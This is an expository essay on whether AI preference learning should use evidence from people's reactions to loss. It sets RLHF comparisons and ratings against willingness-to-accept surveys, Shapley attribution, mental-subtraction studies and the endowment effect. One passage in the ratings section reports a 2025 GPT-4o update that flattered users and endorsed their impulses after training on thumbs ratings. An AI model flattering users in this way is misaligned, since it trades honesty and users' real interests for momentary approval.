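# Reactions to Loss as Evidence of Human Values for AI

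## Preference learning and the case for looking at loss

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses human behaviour or judgments to infer a function that scores how good outcomes are for people. Developers need such a function because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer helpful or a tone kind. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), infers it from people's choices between an AI system's outputs or their ratings of single outputs.

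People also show what they value by how they react to loss. For example, they protest when the council cuts a bus route they had never praised. Loss evidence is any evidence about value that comes from the actual, offered or imagined removal of something a person has. The proposal is that AI systems should learn from this evidence, either instead of comparisons and ratings or in addition to them. Its merits depend less on computer science than on what economists and psychologists have found about how people price, miss and get used to the things they have.

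In a hypothetical case, a chat assistant remembers past conversations. Ruth, one of its users, has told it over several months that her son is allergic to nuts and that she is retraining as a bookkeeper, and the assistant takes both facts into account without being asked. The company that runs the assistant could switch this memory off for a week, and every conversation that week would start without any information from earlier ones.

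### How comparisons become a reward model

Lambert (2025) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model until it can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between its responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score as a stand-in for human approval. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model.

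The approach took its modern form in work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors without special expertise watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which showed the better behaviour. The researchers asked for comparisons because people in some domains found them easier to give than absolute scores. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and human feedback covered less than 1% of what the system did. In another experiment, about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made scoring rule.

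To get from choices to numbers, they used a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose Ruth asks what to cook on Friday. Response A is a full recipe for lentil curry, response B is a list of six dishes with no instructions, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap of 1 means the model predicts that a person will pick A with probability 0.73. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, and the scores move further in the second case. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the predicted probability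 matches how often raters pick A. If 73 raters in 100 pick the recipe, the gap stays near 1, and if 95 pick it, the gap grows to about 2.9.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, which is why Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. Since raters of language models normally compare answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt could be shifted by a different constant without changing any predictions about those comparisons.

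Comparing the two dinner suggestions therefore doesn't measure the value of the assistant's memory. Both leave out nuts because the assistant remembered the allergy when it wrote each of them. If this is worth 3 points to Ruth, the scores become 4.2 and 3.2, and the gap is still 1. Lambert makes the related observation that the answer raters choose need only be better than the alternatives shown, and every answer shown may be wrong. A comparison could capture the value of the memory if one of the two responses came from an assistant without it, but somebody would have to think of showing a rater that pair.

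### Ratings and thumbs

A star rating or a thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it seems to avoid the cancelling that happens in comparisons. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) study how to find the best items in a large pool with a limited budget of human judgments. They note that ratings contain information about the average utility of the items, while comparisons do not. The average is irrelevant to finding the best items, because raising every item's utility by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But it is what matters for measuring the value of something present in every response.

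Ratings have this advantage but are ambiguous, because one person's thumbs-up can mean something different from another's, as Goldberger and Rudi note. Ratings also depend on expectations, which matters for loss. When Ruth gives the lentil curry four stars out of five, she judges it against what she has come to expect from this assistant, and by now she expects it to know about the nuts. If she takes that memory for granted, her rating will leave out its value. A comparison also leaves it out, but there the arithmetic removes it.

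Developers have mostly trained on comparisons. Lambert reports that they commonly keep ratings as additional information about the data, and that they reduce even graded comparisons to a choice between two responses before training. One early project, for example, graded comparisons on an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better."

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have been used directly in training at least once, with bad results. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists an additional reward signal based on these ratings among the likely causes. The company's early view was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Small-scale tests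 with users had looked good before the launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Because several changes were made at once, the episode can't establish how much the ratings alone contributed. It is still a reason to look for evidence about people's interests that doesn't depend on their mood just after reading a reply.

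RLHF can use more than comparisons and ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) includes corrections, advice, natural-language comments and implicit feedback among the signals that researchers have used or could use. Much of the evidence from reactions to loss would count as implicit feedback.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

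Critics of preference learning object to how the field understands values, which is a more basic problem than the choice of signal. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and recorded what each one took values to be. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% relied on maximising a utility function (a numerical score of how good each outcome is).

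The high share of preference-based methods was to be expected, because the team collected papers that cite four well-known works, which are largely about learning from human feedback. The annotators gave the same answer 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 86% on preferences versus principles, but only 75% on whether it defines value at all and 51% on whether it takes values to be fixed or changing. The finding that preferences stand in for values looks solid, but the finer classifications are less reliable.

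In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a philosophical case against the dominant view of alignment, which they call "preferentist". They argue that people construct their preferences on the spot from reasons and values, so a ranking of two options leaves out why one is better. A system that learns only the ranking can't be expected to generalise to new situations in ways the person would endorse. They recommend aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes the same approach and interprets an annotator's choice as a judgment that an output is good of its kind. It adds that training on such choices optimises for judgments made at one point in time, while users and the world keep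 changing.

The case for loss evidence is a proposal for improving preference learning, so it answers only part of this criticism. Ruth's distress at losing the memory may reveal something that her clicks did not, but someone still infers a score from it without hearing her reasons. Anyone persuaded by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that scores are the wrong target will want to hear from Ruth why the memory matters.

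### Two meanings of utility, two prices

Part of the trouble is that "preference" has several meanings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list a disposition to choose one option over another, a subjective liking for it, and a judgment in its favour, all things considered. Psychologists and economists distinguish the first two as decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when she lives through it. The two can differ. For example, a person may pay every month for a gym that she dislikes going to and doesn't miss when it closes.

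Money gives the standard measure of decision utility, and there are two ways to ask for it. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something she lacks. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least she would take to give up something she has. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, define both by indifference. Let V(y, x) be how well off a person is with income y, where x is 1 if she has the thing and 0 if she doesn't. Then:

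V(y − WTP, 1) = V(y, 0)

V(y + WTA, 0) = V(y, 1)

In the first equation, she is as well off paying for the thing as going without it. In the second, she is as well off with the compensation as with the thing. For something small, the two amounts should be close. Suppose Ruth has $2,000 to spend, and V is the natural logarithm of her income, with 0.01 added to the result when she has the assistant's memory. Her WTP is then $19.90 and her WTA is $20.10. Real answers are much further apart. In the studies that Horowitz and McConnell gathered, asking prices were on average about seven times buying prices.

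The equations do not define what counts as a loss. If the company threatens to switch the memory off, and Ruth names the most she would pay to prevent it, her answer satisfies the WTP equation even though she faces a loss. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith (2016), in *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys*, address this by distinguishing the status quo, the situation a person is in, from her reference condition, the situation against which she judges a change. On the second day of the trial week, Ruth's status quo is an assistant that forgets. Her reference condition is probably still one that remembers, so she would see the memory's return as the end of a loss, while a user who signed up that morning would see it as a gain.

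### Five kinds of loss evidence

"How people react to losing something" is too vague a description to train a system on. It covers at least five kinds of evidence, which may conflict and which observers collect at different times.

| Kind of evidence | What an observer records | Ruth and the assistant's memory (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking price | The least money for which she would give the thing up | $20 for a week without it |
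| Predicted feeling | How bad she expects the loss to feel | 8 out of 10 |
| Felt reaction | How bad it feels while the thing is gone | 7 on Monday, 3 by Thursday |
| Behaviour | What she does during the removal and after it | Pastes a page of notes into every new chat; turns the memory back on within a minute of the week's end |
| Verdict looking back | What she concludes once it is over | "I hardly missed it" |

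The asking price and the behaviour both measure decision utility, the first in money and the second in the effort Ruth makes. Only the felt reaction measures experienced utility directly. Ruth may well base her asking price on her prediction of that reaction. If so, any error in the prediction would carry over to the price, and psychologists have often documented such errors. Her verdict is closest to an all-things-considered judgment. It resembles the judgments used in existing RLHF research where evaluators judge an answer after seeing or simulating its consequences.

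Ruth's feelings on Thursday and her verdict suggest that the memory is a minor convenience, but her page of notes suggests that she may feel fine by then because she has rebuilt the memory by hand. A system that learned only from her rating of 3 out of 10 would underestimate how much the memory matters to her, and one that learned only from her prediction of 8 might overestimate it by just as much.

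The kinds of evidence also differ in how they affect the person. Asking for a price or a prediction takes nothing away from Ruth. The other three require actually removing something, and her son could be harmed if the assistant suggests a dish with nuts during that week. But it is easy to give a price or a prediction carelessly. Whittington and colleagues point out that people have little incentive to name their true minimum when a survey asks an open question about compensation, and that such questions draw more protests and refusals than questions about paying.

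### The argument and where it could fail

With these distinctions in hand, the case for loss evidence comes down to five premises.

1. People overlook what they always have.
2. Their choices and ratings therefore miss its value.
3. Removal brings the thing back into view.
4. The strength of the reaction is proportional to the value of what they lost.
5. A learner can read the value off the reaction.

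If all five hold, reactions to loss reveal values that comparisons and ratings leave out, and a system meant to serve people should learn from those reactions.

The claim that people overlook what they always have concerns attention and feeling. The most directly relevant research is on hedonic adaptation, the fading of an emotional response to a lasting change. The claim is useful only if people overlook some things more than others. If they got used to everything at the same rate, their ratings would all be too low but still in the right order.

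The argument that preference data leave out what people overlook conflates two causes. Ruth's ratings may not reflect the memory's value because she no longer notices it. Her comparisons don't reflect it because both options contain the memory, and this would be true even if she thought about it all day. Showing her a response written without the memory would fix the second problem more easily than taking anything away from her. How much of the argument holds depends on how much removal adds to such a comparison, and therefore on whether a person reading two texts side by side can see what she would come to miss over a week.

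People surely notice something when a thing is taken away, but it could be the thing's value, the nuisance of the change, or the fact that somebody took it without asking. Deprivation experiments, in which participants go without something for a set period, test this under controlled conditions. The protest that followed OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is a large uncontrolled case. When people only imagine the loss, the premise depends on how well they can predict their own feelings, which studies of affective forecasting measure.

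The argument depends mainly on the premise that R = k × v, where v is what a thing is worth to a person, R is the strength of her reaction to losing it, and k is a constant. Ranking the assistant's features for Ruth alone requires only that R rises whenever v does. Deciding whether the memory is worth twice as much to her as the voice mode requires R to be proportional to v. Comparing her loss with another user's requires k to be the same for both of them, which is hard to believe of any two people, since some react strongly to small losses and others put up with large ones in silence.

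Other things also change R without changing v. Researchers studying the endowment effect and loss aversion ask whether k is larger for losing a thing than for gaining it and, if so, whether the loss or the gain gives the right value. A broken habit can strengthen the reaction, as can reactance, the urge to resist a restriction simply because it is one. The reaction also fades with time, as in the example of Ruth's Thursday. A person with an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk to fit what she can have, may hardly react to losing something that matters a great deal to her life.

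RLHF already allows for human error, but mostly random error. Christiano and colleagues, for instance, assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors average out as data accumulate, but a habit of overreacting to losses does not. To correct for that habit, a system needs a model of how values produce reactions, which it can't get from the data alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a learner that favours simple explanations can't rule out, from behaviour alone, that people systematically choose what they like least. Similarly, a loud complaint could come from a calm person who lost something valuable or an excitable person who lost something trivial. To tell which, the learner needs outside knowledge about how people generally respond to losing things. It also has to account for users who know that complaints influence the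 product, since they have a reason to complain louder.

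## What removing a thing measures that comparing options does not

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that water is extremely useful but buys almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but buys a great deal. Economists of the 1870s, including William Stanley Jevons and Carl Menger, explained this by distinguishing total value (what a person's whole supply of something is worth to her) from marginal value (what one more unit would add). Prices follow marginal value, and water is so plentiful that one more bucket adds very little.

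Suppose a household uses four buckets of water a day, one each for drinking, cooking, washing and watering the garden. These uses are worth $200, $20, $2 and 10 cents to the family. If somebody takes any one bucket, the family stops watering the garden and loses 10 cents of value. If somebody takes all four, it loses $222.10. The reaction to a removal therefore depends on how much is taken, and only removing all the water measures its total value.

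Comparisons between AI outputs miss total value for a different reason. They show only how much better one answer is than another. Similarly, someone's choices between brands of bottled water don't show how much she values having something to drink, however many brands she tries.

### The missing zero point

Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant c to both leaves the chance that a rater prefers A unchanged:

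e^(r_A + c) / (e^(r_A + c) + e^(r_B + c)) = e^c · e^(r_A) / (e^c · (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The factor e^c cancels. The training penalty depends on the scores only through these probabilities, so every value of c fits the data equally well, and more comparisons would not favour one over another. Each prompt can have its own constant, so scores can't be compared across prompts either. Suppose Ruth asks whether her son can eat a certain pesto and then asks for a name for her houseplant, and the better answer beats the worse one by 1 point in both cases. A reward model could score the pesto answers at 101 and 100 and the plant names at 1 and 0, or the other way round, and its predictions would be the same. A trained model will output particular numbers, but their overall level for each prompt comes from things like the network's starting weights, not from the raters'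 choices.

This does no harm in ordinary RLHF, which only has to find the best answer to each prompt. It matters when a developer wants to know which features to keep, which kinds of question deserve the most care, or whether an answer is better than no answer.

One remedy is to let raters compare an answer with no answer at all. If the empty response is defined to score zero, the gap between it and response A is the value of having A. But nearly everyone will choose the answer. The model predicts that 3 raters in 10,000 will prefer nothing if the gap is 8 points, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 if it is 10 points. A few hundred raters can't distinguish the two, particularly if some of them click carelessly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers 10% of the time, which would hide such a small difference.

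Economists deal with this by offering people a choice between keeping the thing and losing it in return for money, and varying the amount until some people accept and others refuse. This is still a comparison, and economists often analyse it with the same S-shaped curve that underlies Bradley–Terry. The option of losing the thing supplies the zero point that is missing when people only compare options, and money provides a scale long enough to measure how far the thing's value is from zero.

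### The price of a month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis proposed this method for digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), since many of these goods are free and so barely appear in economic statistics. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues later applied it to generative AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). They used the online platform Prolific to survey about 1,500 American users of AI tools in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026.

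Researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month starting the next morning in exchange for a sum of money. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each respondent saw only one offer and answered yes or no, which is easier than coming up with a minimum price.

A single yes or no says little about one person, but the share of people who accept at each price traces a curve. The researchers fitted it with a logit model, in which Λ is the S-shaped function Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) and p is the offer in dollars:

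P(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

The median WTA is the price that half the users would accept, e^(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals from $0 to $500. Median WTA rose from about $3.40 a month in 2025 to about $11.40 in 2026, and mean WTA from $98 to $124.50. (The paper's text twice gives the 2025 median as $2.27, but its table and abstract have the higher figure.)

The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users want a lot of money to give up AI for a month. For example, if five users would accept $2, $5, $11, $105 and $500, the median is $11 and the mean is almost $125. In the 2026 survey, the published median and mean imply that α is about −1 and β is about 0.41. On that curve, 27% of users would accept $1, and 29% would turn down $100.

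Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of respondents refused even $500. Nobody was offered more, so the researchers cut the curve off at $500 when calculating the mean, and they describe this cap as conservative. The cap does lower the mean, but it also largely determines it. If the same curve continued to $1,000, the mean would be about $200. With no cap it would be infinite, because when β is below 1 the share refusing falls too slowly for the area under the curve to be finite. The curve also fits poorly at $500, where it predicts that nearly 18% would refuse rather than the 12% who did. The median is much more reliable, since it would stay the same even if everyone who refused $500 had held out for a million dollars.

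The cap may also affect the trend. Slides by Collis, a member of the team, show a curve with the same $98 mean, on which about half of users would refuse $3 to give up AI. The highest price on the curve is $400, which 12.2% refused. If the curve comes from the 2025 survey, the two means have different caps. A $400 cap in 2026 would have given a mean of roughly $106, removing most of the 27% rise in the mean but not the rise in the median.

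The researchers multiplied the mean by the number of adult users and by twelve months to get a national total. For the United States, this came to $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026. The same group's *What is generative AI worth?* tracker at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab showed $183 billion in July 2026, 58% more than in July 2025. Valuations per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase since then came from growth in the number of users. The totals measure consumer surplus, meaning value beyond what people pay, because a person who gives up a tool also stops paying for it. If Ruth pays $20 a month for her assistant and would accept $15 to go without it, a month of use is worth $35 to her, of which $15 is surplus.

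### Would people really take the money?

Nobody in the AI surveys had to give anything up. People answer differently when their answer has no consequences, which economists call hypothetical bias. A respondent may refuse $100 for a month without her AI tools to show that she values them, or accept it because going without them sounds easy when she doesn't have to do it.

Research on Facebook offers evidence on whether hypothetical surveys give figures that are too high or too low, because the researchers could check whether someone had really stopped using it. In *GDP-B* (2025), Brynjolfsson describes a study, run with Meta, of about 40,000 people in 13 countries. Each person had a 1 in 50 chance that the researchers would carry out their choice, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. About 800 people were drawn, and the 400 or so who had agreed to deactivate their accounts received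 about $20,000 between them. The median valuation was $31 a month overall, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. Valuations with real stakes were higher than hypothetical ones. If AI tools are similar, the survey figures are too low, but the comparison may not carry over because Facebook is a social network that people have used for years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any such bias probably affects all their surveys alike, so the changes are more informative than the levels. They also point out that losing AI for a year might hurt people more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month, because many tasks can wait a month but few can wait a year.

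Frequency of use predicted the asking price best. The median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent users, while the difference was about $9 for using AI at work and $3 for having a paid subscription. A company could therefore learn part of what the survey measures from its own usage logs, without mentioning loss to anyone. But even with all the demographic and usage data, the model left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Ruth's ten questions about allergies would also look the same in a log as someone else's ten questions about celebrities.

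For an AI system that learns from such answers, the main limitation is that the survey priced AI tools as a whole. It shows in dollars that people value having them, which comparisons between answers cannot show, but not how much of that value comes from memory, accuracy or a pleasant manner. Finding that out would require offering to remove each one separately, which brings back the problem of the buckets.

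### When one thing can replace another

Suppose Ruth has two chat assistants that do nearly the same things. Either one alone is worth $40 a month to her, and the two together are worth $42. If she loses one, she switches to the other and is only $2 worse off. Somebody who removed them one at a time and added up the losses would conclude that chat assistants are worth $4 a month to her, but losing both would leave her $42 worse off.

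The leave-one-out method values an item by removing it while everything else stays in place. It undercounts things that can replace each other and overcounts things that are more useful together. Suppose the assistant's memory would be worth $2 to Ruth without the meal planner, the planner $4 without the memory, and the pair $10, because a planner that takes the nut allergy into account is far more useful. Removing the memory then lowers the value by $6 and removing the planner lowers it by $8. These losses add up to $14, although the pair was worth only $10.

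In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint result among the members of a group, and it can also divide value among features. Imagine adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much each one adds when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is the average of those additions. In symbols, with n features and v(S) for the value of having only the features in the set S:

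φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The last bracket is what i adds to that set, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Ruth's first assistant adds $40 when it comes before the second and $2 when it comes after, so its average is $21. By the same reasoning, each bucket of water gets a quarter of $222.10, or about $55.50.

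| Invented case | Value of each alone | Value together | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar assistants | $40, $40 | $42 | $2, $2 (sum $4) | $21, $21 (sum $42) |
| Memory and meal planner | $2, $4 | $10 | $6, $8 (sum $14) | $4, $6 (sum $10) |

Shapley values always add up to the total, but they don't suit every purpose. If one company is deciding whether to close its assistant and the other assistant will stay, Ruth stands to lose $2, not her Shapley value of $21. The leave-one-out figure fails when several removals happen together or when someone uses it to measure general importance. For example, an assistant might keep Ruth's son safe both by remembering his allergy and by checking every recipe against a list of common allergens. Switching off either safeguard produces no reaction, because the other catches the nuts. A system that learned from single removals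 would score both at about zero, and a developer who trusted those scores might remove both.

Shapley attribution avoids that mistake, but it requires the value of every combination of features, and ten features have 1,024 combinations. A computer can test them all on a benchmark, but no company could have Ruth try each one for a week. Researchers can estimate the average from a random sample of the orders in which features could be added, though they would still have to observe people using strange products, such as an assistant with a memory and nothing else.

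Consumers seem to treat AI services as replaceable. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card records covering 174 million American consumers to study who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People differed a lot in how much they valued AI overall and much less in which provider they favoured, and a service was worth less to someone who already had another. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers were still paying after a year. The study covers paying subscribers, who made up 2.9% of consumers in April 2026, but it gives good reason to expect that withdrawing any one service would cause most of them little lasting loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in valuations between users of different tools, or between people who used one tool and those who used several.

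The researchers' question avoided the problem by removing all AI tools at once. But respondents could still expect to fall back on a search engine, and many search engines now include AI answers. Anyone who expected to keep those answers was valuing a smaller loss than the researchers intended.

The surveys also give inconsistent values. In preliminary results from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, Brynjolfsson put the median value of ChatGPT alone at $25 a month. For losing every AI tool, the later paper gives a median of $0.52 in December 2024 and about $3.40 in July 2025. Nobody should want more money to give up one tool than to give up all of them. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, because including more people who barely use AI lowers the median. A learner that treated these medians as accurate would conclude that people are better off losing every AI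 tool than losing ChatGPT alone.

The same difficulty affects larger totals. Brynjolfsson adds up the surplus from 24 categories of digital goods and gets $900 a month, about 18% of average monthly income in the United States. The total allows for replacements within a category, such as Apple Maps for Google Maps, but not across categories, such as social media for news. If one category can replace another, losing both would be a greater loss than the sum indicates. Social networks complicate the total further, because losing one while your friends keep it is different from losing it when they do too.

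### Imagining life without something

Asking people to imagine a loss is easier than causing one, and it may draw their attention to things they have stopped noticing. Psychologists call this exercise mental subtraction. *It's a Wonderful Life* (Koo, Algoe and colleagues, 2008) tested it in four small studies.

The first study had 65 students in four groups. Three groups described something they were grateful for, such as their health or a friend's support. One of these groups then wrote about how it might never have happened and why it was surprising, another wrote about how it was bound to happen and why it was unsurprising, and the third wrote nothing more. The fourth group did no writing. Everyone then rated 13 current feelings on a seven-point scale. The students who wrote about how the thing might never have happened felt better than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly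 from one another. A second study with 120 students produced the same pattern.

The fourth study measured satisfaction with a relationship instead of general mood. Its 88 participants had been with their partners for at least five years and were at least averagely happy with them. Those who spent 15 to 20 minutes writing about how they might never have met their partner became more satisfied with the relationship than those who wrote about how they did meet, or about something else. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, where the usual limit is 0.05).

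People did not predict this result. When Koo and colleagues described the writing tasks to 16 other people in relationships, those asked about the absence task predicted a somewhat worse result than those asked about the story of how they met, and 14 of the 16 said they would rather tell that story. This may be why people seldom think about absence without a prompt. The finding supports the idea that ordinary ratings miss something, but how much they miss is unclear. In the first two studies, students who had imagined the absence of a good thing were not significantly more grateful for it than students who had written about its presence. In the first study, gratitude in both groups was already close to the top of the scale, at 6.75 against 6.56 out of 7, so it had little room to rise.

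Later and much larger studies suggest that imagining the loss adds little to thinking about what one has. In *The efficacy of seven gratitude interventions for promoting subjective well-being*, Dang, Coles and colleagues (2025) compared several exercises in two studies, with 1,155 and 1,579 participants. The second was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had published their hypotheses and plans beforehand. In one exercise, mental subtraction, people listed five things they were grateful for and then described life without one of them. In another, they only made the list. In the preregistered study, gratitude averaged 5.55 out of 7 after mental subtraction, 5.48 after the list alone and 4.50 among people who did neither. In the first study, according to the supplement, subtraction had an advantage over the list of a tenth of a standard deviation for gratitude and practically none for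 positive mood, and neither difference was statistically significant.

This study differed from the 2008 design in that everyone in the subtraction group had made a list first, and nobody wrote about why a good thing was bound to happen. Participants also spent a median of under three minutes on their exercise, far less than the couples did. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (Coles, Dang and colleagues, 2026) then tested six exercises on 10,696 people in 34 countries. Together these improved positive mood by 0.37 standard deviations compared with control tasks, and the differences between exercises were small. One of the six was imagining life without the good things on one's list. The plain list had the weakest effect, according to *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions* (Jones, 2026). So subtraction may add a little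 after all, but sending someone a message of thanks had the largest effect, and that involves no imagined loss.

None of these experiments asked people to put a price on anything or rank what they had, so they can't show whether imagined removal would give a learner a more accurate ordering of what matters. Imagined removal may also work badly where it would be most useful. In the second of the 2008 studies, 11 students chose things that had been part of their lives for more than 17 years, such as a loving family. They found these far less surprising than other students found more recent events, and Koo and colleagues suspected that the 11 had trouble imagining life without the things they chose. Eleven students are too few to confirm this, but if Koo and colleagues were right, people will find it hardest to imagine life without the things they have always had.

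## The endowment effect and loss aversion

Asking people how much money they would take to give up AI for a month works only if their answers reflect what AI is worth to them. But people often want more money for a thing they own than they would have paid to get it, which the economist Richard Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. People may learn what a thing is worth by owning it, which would make the asking price the better measure. Or owning it may raise their asking price without making it more useful, in which case a system that learned from asking prices would overrate whatever people already have.

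### Mugs, tokens and chocolate

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran small markets in which a random half of the students owned an item, such as a mug, and the other half could buy it. If owning a mug doesn't change how much a student values it, about half of the students who like mugs most will be non-owners, so about half of the mugs should be sold.

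The first experiment had 44 students at Cornell University. They first traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated amount of cash, which varied by student. Theory predicted 33 trades over three rounds, and the students made exactly 33. Then 22 of them received a coffee mug that cost $6 at the campus bookstore. In each of four rounds, owners and non-owners marked on a form whether they would trade at each price. One round, picked at random afterwards, was carried out. This time theory predicted 11 trades a round, and the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median non-owner would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

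Some early readers suspected that students had overstated their prices to influence the market. Kahneman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 59 students and a randomly drawn price that nobody could influence. The median owner still wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

Two further experiments added a third group, the choosers, who did not start with a mug. For each sum on the form, they chose between receiving a mug and receiving the money.

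| Median price of a mug | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students, no price tags | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

A seller and a chooser face the same outcomes, since each goes home with either a mug or the same sum of money, and neither spends her own money. The only difference is that the seller already has the mug, which doubled the price she put on it. In the first of these experiments, sellers valued the mug at $4.25 more than buyers did and $4 more than choosers did. In the second, the differences were $5 and $3.50.

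The effect also occurs when no money is involved. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch in which one class received mugs and could swap them for Swiss chocolate, a second received chocolate and could swap it for mugs, and a third chose between the two. In the third class, 56% chose the mug. Of those who started with a mug, 89% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with chocolate traded it for a mug. A learner that saw only one of the first two classes would infer that people prefer whichever item that class was given.

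The sellers can't have learned much about their mugs, because they had owned them for only a few minutes and the buyers had examined a neighbour's. Kahneman and colleagues contrast this instant effect with long ownership, during which people may grow attached to a thing or get better at using it. Ruth has had the assistant's memory for months, so she is a long-term owner. She has learned what the memory is good for, and it has become more useful as it filled up. Suppose she wants $20 to go a week without it, while a newcomer offered either the feature or cash takes the cash at $10. The difference could come from what Ruth knows, from the facts her assistant has stored, or from merely having the memory. The mug experiments show that ownership alone can double a price.

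### When a loss counts double

Kahneman and colleagues explained the effect by loss aversion, a central part of the prospect theory that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published in 1979. According to this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. A common form of its value function is:

v(x) = x^ρ if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ if x < 0

Here x is the gain or loss, ρ controls how quickly additional amounts stop mattering, and λ is the weight on losses relative to gains. A person with λ above 1 is loss averse, and one with λ below 1 is loss tolerant. For example, if ρ = 1 and λ = 2, winning $10 has a value of 10 and losing $10 has a value of −20. A coin toss between the two has an average value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so this person turns it down. She would accept only if the prize were at least $20.

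The same function gives three prices for a mug. Let G be the value of gaining one, in dollars. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard derivation for sellers and buyers. A seller gains money and loses a mug, so she needs at least λG. A buyer gains a mug and loses money, so she pays at most G/λ. A chooser only gains, so λ drops out and her price is G. If G is $3.50 and λ is 2, the three prices are $7.00, $3.50 and $1.75, close to the $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00 in the experiment with price tags. The other experiment fits less well. Its sellers asked 2.3 times as much as the choosers, but its choosers asked only 1.1 times as much as the buyers offered. Those students seem to have treated giving up a mug as a loss, but spending money as hardly a loss at all.

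It is doubtful that loss aversion is the right explanation, and also doubtful that λ is the same for every person and every good. If both were true, asking prices would all be too high by the same factor, and a learner could still get their order right.

### Explanations without loss aversion

Standard economics can produce a gap without loss aversion. Ruth's two prices for the assistant's memory nearly matched because the memory added only 0.01 to the logarithm of her $2,000 income. Suppose a treatment that protects her son from severe reactions adds 1 instead. She would pay up to $1,264 to get it and want at least $3,437 to give it up, because her income limits what she can pay but not what she can ask. Michael Hanemann also showed in 1991 that the gap is small when money can buy something that does the same job and can be enormous when nothing else does.

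This explanation fails for mugs, because the choosers faced the same options as the sellers and were no poorer. It remains plausible for irreplaceable things. If it holds there, a high asking price is not a distortion, because it is the amount that would make up for the loss.

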